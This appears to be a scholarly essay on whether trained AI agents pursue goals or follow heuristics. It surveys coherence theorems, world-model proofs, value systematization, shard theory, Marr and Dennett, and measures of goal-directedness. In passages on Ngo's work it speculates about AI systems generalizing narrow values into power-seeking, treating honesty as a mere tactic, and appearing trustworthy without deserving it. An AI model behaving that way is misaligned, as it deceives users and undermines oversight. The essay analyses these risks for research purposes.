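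Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that coherence arguments give some reason to expect goal-directed behaviour, by which she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Much depends on whether the pressure towards coherence comes from the agent itself or from its training. The agent with the drinks regarded every swap as an improvement worth a cent, so from its own point of view the trader never cheated it, and the loss of 99 cents doesn't obviously give it a reason to change. Training could remove the cycle, but only if the agent met such trades in training and lost reward by accepting them, so an inconsistency that never reduces reward can survive.

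Elliott Thornley goes further in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He denies that any theorem shows that agents are liable to pursue dominated strategies unless they can be represented as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. AI safety writers often claim that such theorems exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy their axioms acts like an expected utility maximiser, but not that an agent that violates an axiom will lose something.

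For cyclic preferences, the money pump fills this gap, at least if the agent considers each trade without planning ahead. Completeness is harder to defend. An agent might have no preference between a trip to Rome and a bicycle, and still have none when someone adds €10 to the trip. An agent that valued the two equally would prefer the trip once the €10 was added, so this agent's preferences are incomplete. It could swap the trip plus €10 for the bicycle, then swap the bicycle for the trip alone, and end up €10 worse off. It can prevent this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already given up. Having given up the trip plus €10, it refuses the plain trip and keeps the bicycle. It avoids the loss, but no utility function describes its preferences, since the bicycle would have to be worth exactly as much as the trip both with and without the €10.

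Critics of Thornley reply that his definition of a coherence theorem is too narrow. On a looser definition, a coherence theorem assumes that an agent doesn't harm itself in some specified way, and concludes that we can describe the agent as consistent in some specified way. Many theorems fit this definition. But to apply one to a trained network, we need to know which kinds of self-harm its training penalized. Studies of the coherence of language models' choices now bear on this empirical question.

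### What a flexible agent must know

An agent can choose actions by their outcomes only if it can predict those outcomes. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment, however it was built or trained.

They assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent observes the state fully, can get from any state to any other, and faces transition probabilities that never change. The agent is a policy that maps the history so far and a goal ψ to an action. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state immediately, at the next step or eventually. More complex goals combine up to n of these in sequence, or offer a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be to either repair a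 machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

Richens and colleagues don't assume that the agent is rational in the sense of the axioms above. They assume only that it is competent, which means that for every goal with up to n steps

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{agent}) \ge (1-\delta)\, P(\text{success} \mid \text{best policy})$$

If the best possible policy achieves a goal 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent has to achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time.

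Under these assumptions, the agent's policy is enough to estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The estimate P̂ satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.25 when n is 10, 0.11 when n is 50, and 0.01 when n is 5,000. If an agent can handle goals of 5,000 steps, it must encode the probability of such a transition to within about 0.03 even with δ = 0.9, which allows it to do only a tenth as well as the best policy. Agents can remain ignorant of rare transitions, because the error can be large compared with the probability itself.

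In the proof, we extract this information by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which alternative it pursues. Suppose a lever opens a door with an unknown probability. We give the agent the goal of pressing the lever 50 times and having the door open either at most k times or more than k times, and it must commit to one alternative with its first action. A perfectly competent agent picks the likelier alternative. If it picks "more than k" for every k up to 14, and "at most k" from 15 upwards, we can infer from these choices alone that the door opens on about 15 presses in 50, or 30 per cent of the time.

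Richens and colleagues prove that the result doesn't extend to agents that can only pursue goals about the next state, since one may be able to learn nothing about the transition probabilities from even an optimal policy for such goals. They also tested a simplified version of their procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents did well on average but failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

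The theorem counts against the idea that an agent could use shallow rules to complete long and varied tasks without learning how its world works, but not against heuristics in general. A huge table listing an action for each goal and history would meet the definition of competence if its entries were good enough, and the same procedure would extract a world model from it. Richens and colleagues explicitly say they prove that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

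A world model doesn't give the agent a goal of its own either. In the theorem, the goal is an input, and the same policy pursues whichever goal it receives. We can't deduce from the theorem what the agent would do without an instruction, or whether it would keep pursuing anything from one instruction to the next. The theorem also assumes an agent that is already good at achieving goals, so it can't explain why training would produce such an agent.

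### Value systematization

Other arguments concern how an agent that starts with many narrow values could end up with a few broad ones. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes a process in which an agent learns to represent its earlier values as "examples or special cases of other simpler and more broadly-scoped values". Ngo compares this to scientific progress, such as when physicists came to see Newtonian mechanics as a special case of general relativity. His clearest example is utilitarianism. Someone may at first value honesty for its own sake, then become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only because it usually increases welfare, and start lying whenever that is useful.

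Ngo sees this as a compromise between simplicity and what he calls conservatism, the preservation of the values an agent already has. In neural networks, the pressure towards simplicity could come from gradient descent's known bias towards simple solutions, and from techniques that developers add to strengthen it. Conservatism could arise because each training step changes the network only slightly. The model might also contribute by reasoning about how to trade off its values in a new situation, and training could then build its conclusion into the weights.

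Ngo expects AI systems to learn many narrow values early. Users would approve of some, such as honesty. Others would be acceptable only in some contexts, such as gaining access to more tools, and users would reward a few by mistake, such as appearing trustworthy without deserving it. As long as a system has many such values, Ngo expects it to behave tolerably, because seizing power would conflict with several of them at once. But a system that values curiosity, new tools and stockpiles of resources could come to see all three as ways of gaining power over the world. This broader value would apply in situations that the narrow ones never covered, and the system could come to treat honesty as only a tactic. Ngo therefore considers systematization the most plausible route to broad misaligned goals.

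Ngo elsewhere places heuristics and agents on one spectrum. He is sympathetic to shard theory but thinks its supporters overlook the possibility that a negotiation between shards could end with a coalition that leaves some of them almost powerless. Having many shards at the start therefore doesn't guarantee that the decent ones keep their influence.

Ngo also gives several reasons for doubt. Systematization can have good results, as when an AI system merges human morality and cooperation with other AIs into benevolence towards everyone. Values can also become narrower. A model that values acquiring resources may end up valuing only money if it is then trained in settings where money is the only resource. Simple values may also need complicated strategies, such as working out how every action affects total welfare, so it is unclear how much simpler the agent as a whole becomes. Ngo agrees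 that the whole account is very speculative.

### Heuristics compiled into a goal

Thane Ruthenis gives a more mechanical account in *Value Formation* (2022). His agent begins with many heuristics, each of which responds to some part of its world model. Training then adds a general planner that can work out how to reach any target. Ruthenis argues that training can't simply make reward the planner's target. The heuristics contain a lot of useful knowledge that the planner can't access, so removing them would make the agent worse, and training proceeds only by small improvements. Instead, the heuristics at first set the planner's targets. Meanwhile, the planner infers each heuristic's apparent purpose from when it fires and what it tends to achieve, and stores that purpose as a goal.

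The planner then looks for goals that it can merge. Suppose one heuristic keeps a quantity x near 3, another keeps y near 4, and in training a third quantity z always equals x + y. The planner finds that the two heuristics together hold z near 7 and treats this as their purpose. The agent then pursues that target for z and drops the targets for x and y. If the environment changes so that z equals x + 2y, the old heuristics would let z rise to 11, whereas the new agent would adjust x and y to bring it back to 7. Ruthenis compares this to a man who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows, decides that he really values status, and would now happily exchange them for yachts and champagne.

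The goal that emerges depends on the order of events. In another of Ruthenis's examples, someone enjoys pictures of spiders and facts about them, and concludes that he likes spiders. Then he moves to a country full of them and finds that they frighten him. He might decide that he likes spiders from a distance, or suppress the fear. If he had grown up among spiders, he might never have concluded that he liked them. Some goals, such as a taste in fruit and an opinion about commas, may never merge. A heuristic that can interfere with merging can also avoid being merged, which is how Ruthenis explains people who hold on to strict moral rules. So even if Ruthenis is right that agents move towards a unified goal, we could rarely predict what it would be.

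Ruthenis's reasons for expecting the merger are largely the arguments above. An agent with scattered goals would be open to money pumps, take a long time to run through its list of goals, and do worse in unfamiliar places. The first and last of these arguments have the gaps already described. One critic also saw no reason why the heuristics should lose control to the planner, when more general shards could simply direct it. Ruthenis replied that a planner with the right goal would outperform any fixed set of heuristics, because it could construct whatever heuristics a new environment required. That may be so, but Turner's gunsmith could argue much the same for giving wolves rifles, and the advantage alone doesn't show that training would produce such a planner. Unlike the gunsmith, Ruthenis does try to describe a path of small steps, though nobody has yet observed a network taking it.

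### Why resolve the conflicts at all?

By 2023 Ruthenis had come to doubt part of this story. In a comment on *Value systematization*, he asked why an agent that values X, Y and Z would rewrite itself to value W just because W sums them up neatly. He thought it would use W as a shortcut for quick planning and keep checking the results against X, Y and Z. For example, an agent that cares about Alice and Bob might work to improve the whole economy, but for their sake. On this view, people replace the narrow value with the broad one because they forget that the broad one was a means to it, and an ideal agent wouldn't make that mistake.

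Ngo answered that the narrow values are often too vague to be preserved. Many people think it is right to pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from several people towards one, wrong to push someone onto the track to save several, and morally irrelevant whether one uses a lever or one's hands. When these rules conflict, they give no definite answer, but a more systematic view does. He expects highly capable minds to be able to notice and correct parts of their thinking that don't make sense.

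Another commenter asked why such a mind wouldn't just follow whichever value feels stronger at the time, as people do constantly. Chan's toy model of shards settles every conflict roughly this way, by comparing scores. An agent could also add exceptions to its rules, so that which rule it follows depends on the case. Chess players seem to improve partly by learning ever finer exceptions to the rules they started with.

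Ngo explains why an agent needs some way of settling conflicts, but scores and exceptions could also settle them. His argument for broad goals requires a pressure towards simplicity strong enough to rule out the exceptions. He expects that pressure to be weaker in AI systems than in people, because artificial networks have more capacity and more data. His account is therefore convincing about the possibility that broad goals could emerge, but less so about whether they will.

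The human evidence is also less clear than it looks. One commenter doubted that many self-described hardcore utilitarians really are utilitarian. They seemed to him more like people in whom a somewhat confused verbal part fights with other parts and sometimes suppresses them. Another compared a written statement of one's values to a map. A person can choose to follow the map when it conflicts with what he cares about, but he will probably feel bad afterwards because he still has his original values. Ngo notes that people systematize their morals far more than their taste in food, and one commenter pointed to evidence that this habit is strongest among educated Westerners. If systematic values are partly something people learn to profess, they are weaker evidence about what minds do in general, though a language model trained on human writing might learn to profess them too.

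### Is planning a social habit?

Ngo, Ruthenis and the shard theorists all assume that general planning can grow out of simpler behaviour through learning. One dissenter argues that in people, what we call long-term planning is instead a collection of separate habits picked up from others. Someone who orders a cake a week before he wants to eat it may be following a learned custom of ordering food in advance rather than searching through a model of the future. It is hard to see how reinforcement could have taught him the connection, because the reward arrives a week after the action. Most school leavers, on this view, likewise choose a university because that is what people do at their age. He thinks human behaviour looks goal-directed because habits that happened to work brought status to the people who had them, and others copied those habits.

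If this is right, there may be no simple core of agency for training to discover, and less reason to fear that a network will develop hidden goals as a by-product of learning to plan. But the evidence is mostly introspection, and the dissenter admits he knows little about the relevant sciences. The claim also can't be true of all planning. Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed a lever less for a food that had made them ill, and they hadn't learned this by copying other rats. The dissenter accepts that animals have general ways of getting around their immediate surroundings, so his claim is about plans that stretch over days or years. It fits language models, which learn from descriptions of human plans, better than it fits a network that learns to solve mazes by trial and error with nobody to imitate.

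## The view that goals and heuristics are not alternatives

Shard theorists describe heuristics that develop into planning, and Ngo puts heuristics and agents on one spectrum, so neither camp treats goals and heuristics as strict opposites. A third group thinks the opposition was a mistake from the start, and its members make three different claims.

The levels claim is that "goal" describes what a system achieves and "heuristic" describes how it computes its actions, so both words can apply to the same network. The composition claim is that simple heuristics combine into larger, more goal-directed parts, which combine into still larger ones. The mixture claim is that real agents plan in some situations and follow rules of thumb in others, with no sharp border between the two.

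Each claim can be true when the others are false. The levels claim is true of the stored copy of policy C, because the copy reaches the coin by lookup. The other two claims are false of it, because its entries don't combine into anything larger and it never plans. A robot with a hand-written planner and a separate braking reflex is a mixture, but its planner isn't made of reflexes.

### What a system achieves and how it computes

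The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) argued that to understand any information-processing device, we have to explain it at three levels. His example is a supermarket cash register. At the top level, we say what the register computes and why. It adds prices because a shop needs a total that is zero if the customer buys nothing, doesn't depend on the order of the goods, stays the same if the customer splits them into two piles and pays for each separately, and returns to zero after a full refund. Only addition meets these conditions. At the middle level, we say how the register represents numbers and which procedure it follows, such as adding decimal digits from right to left and carrying. At the bottom level, we describe the gears or circuits.

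The levels constrain each other only loosely. A child adding on paper may follow the same procedure as the register. Two researchers used Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, to build a machine that plays tic-tac-toe.

Marr's top level of description includes the "goal of the computation". A cash register adds by carrying digits, so it would be pointless to argue about which of the two it does. According to the levels claim, it is just as pointless to argue about whether a network pursues a goal or follows heuristics. Marr complained that early AI researchers confused the two levels by treating a heuristic program for a task as a theory of the task. As a result, they often had to run a program to find out whether it would handle a new case.

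Marr's levels don't determine which goal to ascribe, though. In training, "reach the coin" and "step right" both fit policy A. The shopkeeper's needs determine a cash register's goal, but the designer's intention can't determine a trained network's, because the network may have failed to learn the intended goal.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, would choose between such descriptions by how well they predict. He compares three strategies. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to a system's parts. From the design stance, we assume that the system works as designed, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that if the intentional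 stance reliably predicts much of a system's behaviour, the system really does have beliefs and desires.

Dennett argues that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it then predicts well is an objective fact, so goals do not exist only in the observer's mind. He imagines Martians who know enough physics to predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares. Unless they also see him as placing an order, they miss the fact that countless other movements and sounds would have had the same effect on the market.

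Dennett distinguishes this pattern in behaviour from a possible second pattern inside the head, in which each belief has its own piece of machinery. He expects that some version of the second pattern is real, but says the reasons for believing in it are not overwhelming, and that doubting it gives us no reason to doubt the first. If he is right, researchers could correctly predict what a network does across many situations by attributing a goal to it, even if they never find a part of the network that represents that goal.

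A system's behaviour still limits what can be inside it. A simple thermostat could control the water level in a tank if someone connected it to different equipment, so its internal states are barely about heat. Dennett imagines adding an eye that recognises shivering people, some geography (Winnipeg is cold in December), and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs, and its internal structure has to become more complicated. He notes that a ten per cent increase in what a system must handle can multiply its complexity many times, so a brain presumably doesn't work by listing responses. The corridor with a million possible layouts raises the same problem on a small scale. Dennett finds no "magic moment" at which a thermostat turns into something that truly represents its world.

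### The missing middle

Dennett's thermostat improves because an engineer keeps adding parts, but the composition claim is about how a system could become more goal-directed without an engineer. Ngo thinks the most useful version of shard theory would describe "subagents" that form in a hierarchy, from heuristics or from smaller subagents, and that become more goal-directed towards the top. He says the idea is old, and that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, framed intelligence this way in *Society of Mind*. Such a hierarchy could form through value systematization, as in Ngo's example of the person who becomes a utilitarian. Pope and Turner agree that shards consist of smaller shards. Ngo complains that they are so keen to deny that agents maximise utility that they neglect the upper part of the hierarchy.

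A small program composed of several rules can have a goal in the behavioural sense even though none of the rules has one. Suppose an agent in a grid world follows three rules. The first marks the cell where the coin is, the second takes a step towards the marked cell if the way is free, and the third follows the edge of an obstacle until the way is free again. None of these rules compares outcomes, but together they take the agent to the coin in many untested layouts, including ones with simple walls. If we change the first rule so that it marks the key while the door is locked and the coin otherwise, the agent fetches the key first.

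However, a programmer chose those rules and made them fit together. In neural networks, the composition claim requires training to do this, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, complains that shard theory doesn't explain how. In his summary, the theory starts with very simple shards, such as "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it", and ends with competing shards that have beliefs and desires and even negotiate with each other. "What happens in the middle?" he asks. Researchers had always expected an advanced AI system to begin as a crude bag of heuristics and end as a rational agent, but how it would get there was a mystery. Kokotajlo thinks shard theory reproduces this mystery on a smaller scale inside the agent's head. He still considers it an improvement on both the bag of heuristics and the utility maximiser.

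Turner replied that the hole was "somewhat smaller than you make out, but still substantial". He pointed to the part of the juice story in which planning develops. He also doubted that mature shards are best modelled as rational agents, though he said he was confused about the ways in which they are and aren't agentic. He was then trying to write pseudocode for how an agent made of shards would plan and reflect. He later told Ngo that he had once written about the question in some detail but burned out before getting past the introductory material. He had also come to think that theory was less important until he had confirmed that real networks develop several situational shards, so he turned to experiments.

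The juice story explains how a grabbing reflex could lead to a rule that depends on a predicted outcome. Ngo's utilitarian example starts with a person who already has moral values and can reflect on them. Neither explains the step in between, where a set of outcome-based rules would have to become something with a lasting aim of its own. The composition claim is plausible, but it has not yet been worked out in much detail for trained networks.

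### Clean and messy goal-directedness

People who argue about AI risk often assume that an agent's goals are separate from its abilities. In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes this picture as a "goal slot" plus a "goal-pursuing engine". The engine includes the agent's model of the world, its ability to reason from ends to means, and its other skills. If an agent is cleanly goal-directed, training can change what is in the slot, and the same engine will immediately work towards the new goal. In Policy C, the route search is the engine, and the five bits that specify the coin's cell are the slot.

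The behaviour of an agent with messy goal-directedness comes from a mix of heuristics, impulses and desires that different situations trigger. It is hard to say which of these are final goals and which are means, skills or beliefs. Carlsmith imagines two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to donate his wages to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals or money but enjoys doing the work efficiently. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob will be distressed and will handle the animals more gently than the job demands. A clean agent could apply the same abilities to a different goal without performing any worse, but Bob's compassion affects both what he wants and what he can do.

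Carlsmith says he isn't fully clear about the distinction, and warns against confusing it with a difference in levels of description. Even the cleanest planner consists of small local computations that don't look goal-directed. Finding simple rules inside a network therefore doesn't show that the network is messy, since a route-search program also looks like simple rules when read one line at a time.

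Carlsmith connects messiness with a scale that runs from "sphex-ish" behaviour, named after a digger wasp, to flexible behaviour. A sphex-ish system seems to pursue a goal but follows brittle heuristics that stop serving the goal when its inputs change a little. He places people somewhere in the middle. A person can hear an unfamiliar task described, reason about how to do it, and often do a decent job at the first attempt, but can also take a cookie while walking past the jar without having decided to.

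He expects even quite advanced AI systems to stay partly sphex-ish. Explicit reasoning is more useful in varied environments, but heuristics often do better when an agent has to act quickly within a familiar range of situations. A bond trader with well-trained instincts will often outperform one who reasons through every trade, even if those instincts would fail in the cryptocurrency market. All agents have limited resources and experience, so more explicit reasoning won't always improve their performance.

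Neuroscientists have had a similar debate about model-based learners, which search forward through consequences, and model-free learners, which store a value for each action. Collins and Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, agree that the distinction has been useful, but argue that we often can't tell from behaviour which kind of learner produced it.

One of their examples of a model-free method that can look model-based uses a "successor representation". For each action a in situation s, the learner stores M(s, a, s′), the number of times it expects to visit each later situation s′. It stores the worth of each situation, w(s′), separately. The value of an action is then

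$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M(s,a,s')\, w(s')$$

Suppose a rat uses a successor representation and expects pressing a lever to lead to food once (M = 1). If the food is worth 1, so is the press. When illness reduces the food's worth to 0, the value of the press immediately falls to 0 too, so the rat stops pressing without searching forward and passes the devaluation test. Now suppose the food is still good, but the rat sees someone disconnect the lever from the feeder. A planner that updated its model of the lever would stop pressing. This rat still has M = 1, so it keeps pressing until its own experience at the lever corrects the number.

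A planner can also appear to act from habit. It has to identify its goal, search its model for a way to reach it, and carry out the plan. An animal that plans how to get food by pressing a lever will keep pressing after the food has made it ill if it doesn't update its goal. Behaviour can look model-free, too, when it comes from a simple rule such as "repeat what worked, otherwise switch".

Collins and Cockburn conclude that the ways individuals learn and choose vary along far more than two dimensions. Kool, Cushman and Gershman, in *Competition and cooperation between multiple reinforcement learning systems*, add that the model-based and model-free systems cooperate in many ways as well as compete. These arguments support the mixture claim, but they also count against replacing the dichotomy with a single scale from habit to planning. An animal that uses a successor representation and one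 that plans but often forgets to update its goal could both seem to be halfway along that scale, yet they would react differently to the next change.

### The difference that survives

The mimicry has limits, as the disconnected lever shows. A stored value, a successor representation and a forward search can lead to the same choice after one change to the task and different choices after another. Drummond and Niv call the model-based and model-free algorithms "qualitatively different" and note that they sometimes lead to different actions. In an example from Collins and Cockburn, a student goes to the cafeteria for lunch and happens to find a stand with delicious samples from a new café elsewhere on campus. The next day, a planner would go to the café, but a model-free learner would return to the cafeteria because that choice led to the good food.

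Marr also gives reasons to care about the difference. The levels are only loosely connected, but he observes that different algorithms tend to fail "in radically different ways" when they lack information or reach the limits of their performance. Evidence from human perception convinced him and his colleague Tomaso Poggio that the brain does not use their first algorithm for combining the images from the two eyes, but they did not change their account of what the brain was computing.

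Marr's description of the housefly shows how this works in an animal. About five rigid, independent systems control its flight. One of them steers towards a small moving patch, using only the patch's direction and how fast that direction changes. If the patch is another fly a few inches away, the housefly intercepts it. If the patch is an elephant a hundred yards away, the housefly sets off after it but fails to intercept it, because the system is tuned for nearby flies. "It chases flies" and "it steers towards small moving patches" predict the same behaviour around nearby flies but different behaviour around distant elephants.

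The claim that goals and heuristics describe a network at different levels is therefore correct, but it doesn't settle the original dispute. Both descriptions can be accurate within some range of situations. Outside that range, how the network computes its actions determines whether the goal still describes what it does. The dispute began with agents that fail in new situations, where the two descriptions are most likely to predict different actions.

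The blogger Dragon God, in *Contra Strong Coherence*, grants that we can define a spectrum of goal-directedness but argues that one end of it is different in kind. The essay calls an agent strongly coherent if it has unchangeable final goals, or, more formally, if its choices approximately follow the rule

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, U(s)$$

where P(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and U is a single utility function that never changes. Dragon God thinks that people, other animals and neural networks instead have values of the kind shard theory describes. Coherence then works on these values, for instance by discouraging choices that are plainly self-defeating, without replacing them with one ranking.

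The essay's main evidence comes from evolution. Mammals that felt fear, played and formed friendships left more offspring, but mammals value these things for their own sake, not as a means to having offspring. Dragon God argues that if evolution produced many separate values, we should not expect other processes that build intelligent systems to produce a maximiser of one simple function. Dragon God describes the essay as low-confidence speculation. Evolution is also only one such process, and it can't check whether an animal's reasoning about offspring is correct, so it may be a poor guide to what gradient descent does.

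One critic replied that coherence is a matter of degree. Full coherence would take more computation than any real system has, so even a superintelligent system would fall short of it, though perhaps by too little to matter to us. *AI agents have contextual utility functions* offers a way to describe more and less coherent agents together, by replacing the utility function U(s) with U(s, c), where c is the context in which the agent evaluates a state s. An agent with one fixed utility function is the special case in which c makes no difference. This puts agents on one scale, according to how much the context changes their preferences.

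The essay also argues that fixed preferences are rare. For example, there are 6 ways to rank three outcomes without ties. If an agent can have a different ranking in each of ten contexts, there are 6¹⁰ (about 60 million) possible combinations, and only 6 use the same ranking everywhere. The essay concludes that untrained agents, whose policies are random, are strongly biased towards contextual preferences. But counting possibilities doesn't tell us what training will produce. Almost all functions that fit a set of training data give arbitrary answers on new data, yet trained networks often generalise well because training favours some functions over others.

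A contextual utility function can fit any behaviour, just as Shah's construction can, if the context includes everything that has happened so far. To make a prediction, we have to say beforehand which features of the situation matter. For example, if we claim that an agent wants coins in red rooms and keys in blue ones, a single choice of a coin over a key in a blue room would count against the claim.

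### Thermostats and lecterns

A graded concept of goals risks becoming so broad that it is useless for prediction. Dennett considers this objection using the example of the lectern in his lecture hall. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This description fits the lectern's behaviour, because a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would stay where it was.

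Dennett answers that this description gives us no predictive power we didn't already have. We already knew that the lectern would stay put, and we attributed beliefs to it that matched. The same answer rules out the goal tailored to policy B's rule. The case for a thermostat is slightly stronger than for a lectern, and Dennett is willing to say that it has beliefs. But he concedes that the difference of degree between a thermostat and a person is so great that we learn very little about how one works by understanding the other.

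Saying that an agent is "somewhat goal-directed" is therefore not much use by itself. Carlsmith imagines someone who calls a model goal-directed but means only that it reliably gets high reward in training. This person isn't predicting what the model will do elsewhere, or even that its behaviour will point in any consistent direction. The usage isn't false, but it can't support a warning that the model will pursue the wrong thing, or a reassurance that it won't. Both require us to say which goal the agent has, in which situations, and what it would do if a particular thing changed. Numerical measures of goal-directedness are useful to the extent that they help answer these questions.

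### Three cruxes

Someone could accept the levels, composition and mixture claims and still not know what to expect from a particular trained network. The remaining disagreement is about three questions of fact, and the answers could change people's minds.

The disagreement depends partly on how agents behave outside their training distribution. If a trained agent keeps steering towards the same outcome when experimenters move its target, block its path or make its usual reward worthless, a single goal describes it well. If it pursues different outcomes depending on the features of each situation, shard theory describes it better. Experimenters need to test several kinds of change, because an agent can adapt to one and fail to adapt to another, as the rat with the successor representation does.

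The disagreement also depends on how agents work internally. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* conjectures that, given complicated enough goals and varied enough environments, an agent that behaves as if it has a goal will also contain an explicit representation of the goal and a process that optimises for it. The essay leaves open whether a "heuristic grab-bag" could do equally well. Researchers could support the explicit-goal view by finding a part of a network that they can change to redirect its behaviour without damaging its skills. If every change that redirected behaviour also damaged the skills, or worked only in some contexts, the grab-bag view would be more accurate.

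The last crux is whether systems become more coherent as they become more capable. Dragon God asks for demonstrations that this happens with longer training or greater size. If it does, the messiness of today's networks is weak evidence about their successors. Carlsmith's two pressures have opposite effects here, since varied tasks favour explicit reasoning and familiar ones favour heuristics. The trend could also change once systems can modify themselves. One commenter on *Contra Strong Coherence* expects a sufficiently intelligent agent made of shards to reshape them into something more like a utility function, because it would then get more of what it wants. Dragon God objects that this assumes what it needs to prove, and would refuse a pill that turned its taker into a maximiser of one simple function. An agent with contextual values might refuse such a change for the same reason. But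 as another commenter pointed out, it could keep its own values and still build a separate system with a fixed goal.

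## Measuring goal-directedness by degree

Researchers have proposed several measures of goal-directedness. Three of the measures below score how well some goal explains an agent's behaviour. The fourth starts from a given goal and scores how much of its ability a language model uses to pursue it. Policy A, which always steps right, can score highly on all four.

### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. An observer records what goes into a system and what comes out, then compares two kinds of explanation. A "device" explanation is a rule that links inputs directly to outputs. An "agent" explanation names a goal and predicts that the system will mostly take the best action for it. The observer starts with a probability of one half for each kind and updates by Bayes' rule:

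$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{history}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

M_g is the probability of the observed outputs under the agent explanations, averaged over all the candidate goals. M_d is the corresponding average for the device explanations.

A high score means that a goal predicts the behaviour better than a direct rule does. A falling stone gets a low score, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The part of AlphaGo that proposes moves can play Go well without any search, and Orseau and colleagues think there is a strong case for explaining it as an agent. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short. We therefore can't tell from the score whether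 a system searches or only reacts.

They tested the idea on an object that moves around a grid containing coloured balloons. The device explanations could use only the kind of cell in front of the object and the object's last move, and the candidate goals were the four balloons. The test classified an object that ran in circles as a device, and one that went straight to a particular place as an agent. An object that changed goals could still count as an agent, as long as it did so rarely.

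Their formulas can give policy A a surprisingly high probability of being an agent. Suppose the four candidate goals are the right end of the corridor and three places to the left of the start. After ten steps to the right, the policy's path has a probability of about 1/44 under the agent explanations. It has a probability of 1/286 under the device explanations, because they include no prior information about which of four moves goes with an empty cell ahead. The probability that policy A is an agent is then 87 per cent. In a longer corridor, it would reach 99.8 per cent after 100 steps. But if a wall blocks the way after five steps and the policy pushes against it ten times, the probability drops to about 1 in 19,000.

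The corridor without a wall also shows that this number measures the observer's confidence about which kind of explanation fits, not the policy's degree of goal-directedness. Between ten steps and 100, the observer becomes more confident, but Policy A does not become more goal-directed.

The result also depends on how the observer weighs explanations before seeing any behaviour. The observer could give less weight to explanations that take longer to compute, but Orseau and colleagues warn that almost everything might then look like an agent, because their formula doesn't count the time needed to solve each agent's planning problem. They suggest squaring the prior probability of every goal to compensate. For a goal that takes 20 bits to describe, this lowers the prior from about one in a million to one in a trillion, which could easily change whether a borderline system is classified as an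 agent.

### Predicting choices from a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a measure that comes in degrees. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is how much better we predict an agent's choices when we assume that it pursues a certain goal, expressed as a utility function U, than when we assume that it chooses at random.

Knowing the goal isn't enough to predict the choices, because the agent may pursue it well or badly. For every level of success that is possible, the measure therefore uses the most random policy that achieves that level on average. These policies form the set Π_U, and the score comes from whichever of them predicts the agent best:

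$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\hat\pi \in \Pi_U} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\log \hat\pi(a_t \mid o_t) - \log \frac{1}{n_t}\right)\right]$$

Here a_t is the agent's action at step t, o_t is what it observes, and n_t is the number of actions it can choose from.

Take a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right, equally often, and makes a single choice of direction. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model in Π_U does the same. With logarithms to base 2, its score is

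$$0.8 \log_2 \frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \log_2 \frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.54 - 0.26 = 0.28 \text{ bits}$$

MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give 0.19 for the same result. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because the cheese's location predicts its choices just as well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative whenever the agent does worse than chance.

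We can treat each trip in the corridor as a single choice between left and right. The table gives the scores in bits, first with the coin always at the right end, as in training, and then with the coin placed at random in one of the other 20 cells.

| Policy | Training: coin | Training: right end | Random coin: coin | Random coin: right end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (always right) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
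| B (coin within three cells, otherwise right) | 1 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| C (searches for the coin) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In training, every policy gets the maximum score for both goals. When the coin is on each side equally often, policy A scores 0 bits for the coin because it heads towards the coin only half the time. It still scores 1 bit for the right end, the same as policy C scores for the coin, although policy A is a fixed rule that ignores its input. Policy B heads towards the coin in 13 of the 20 cases and to the right in 17, so each goal explains part of its behaviour.

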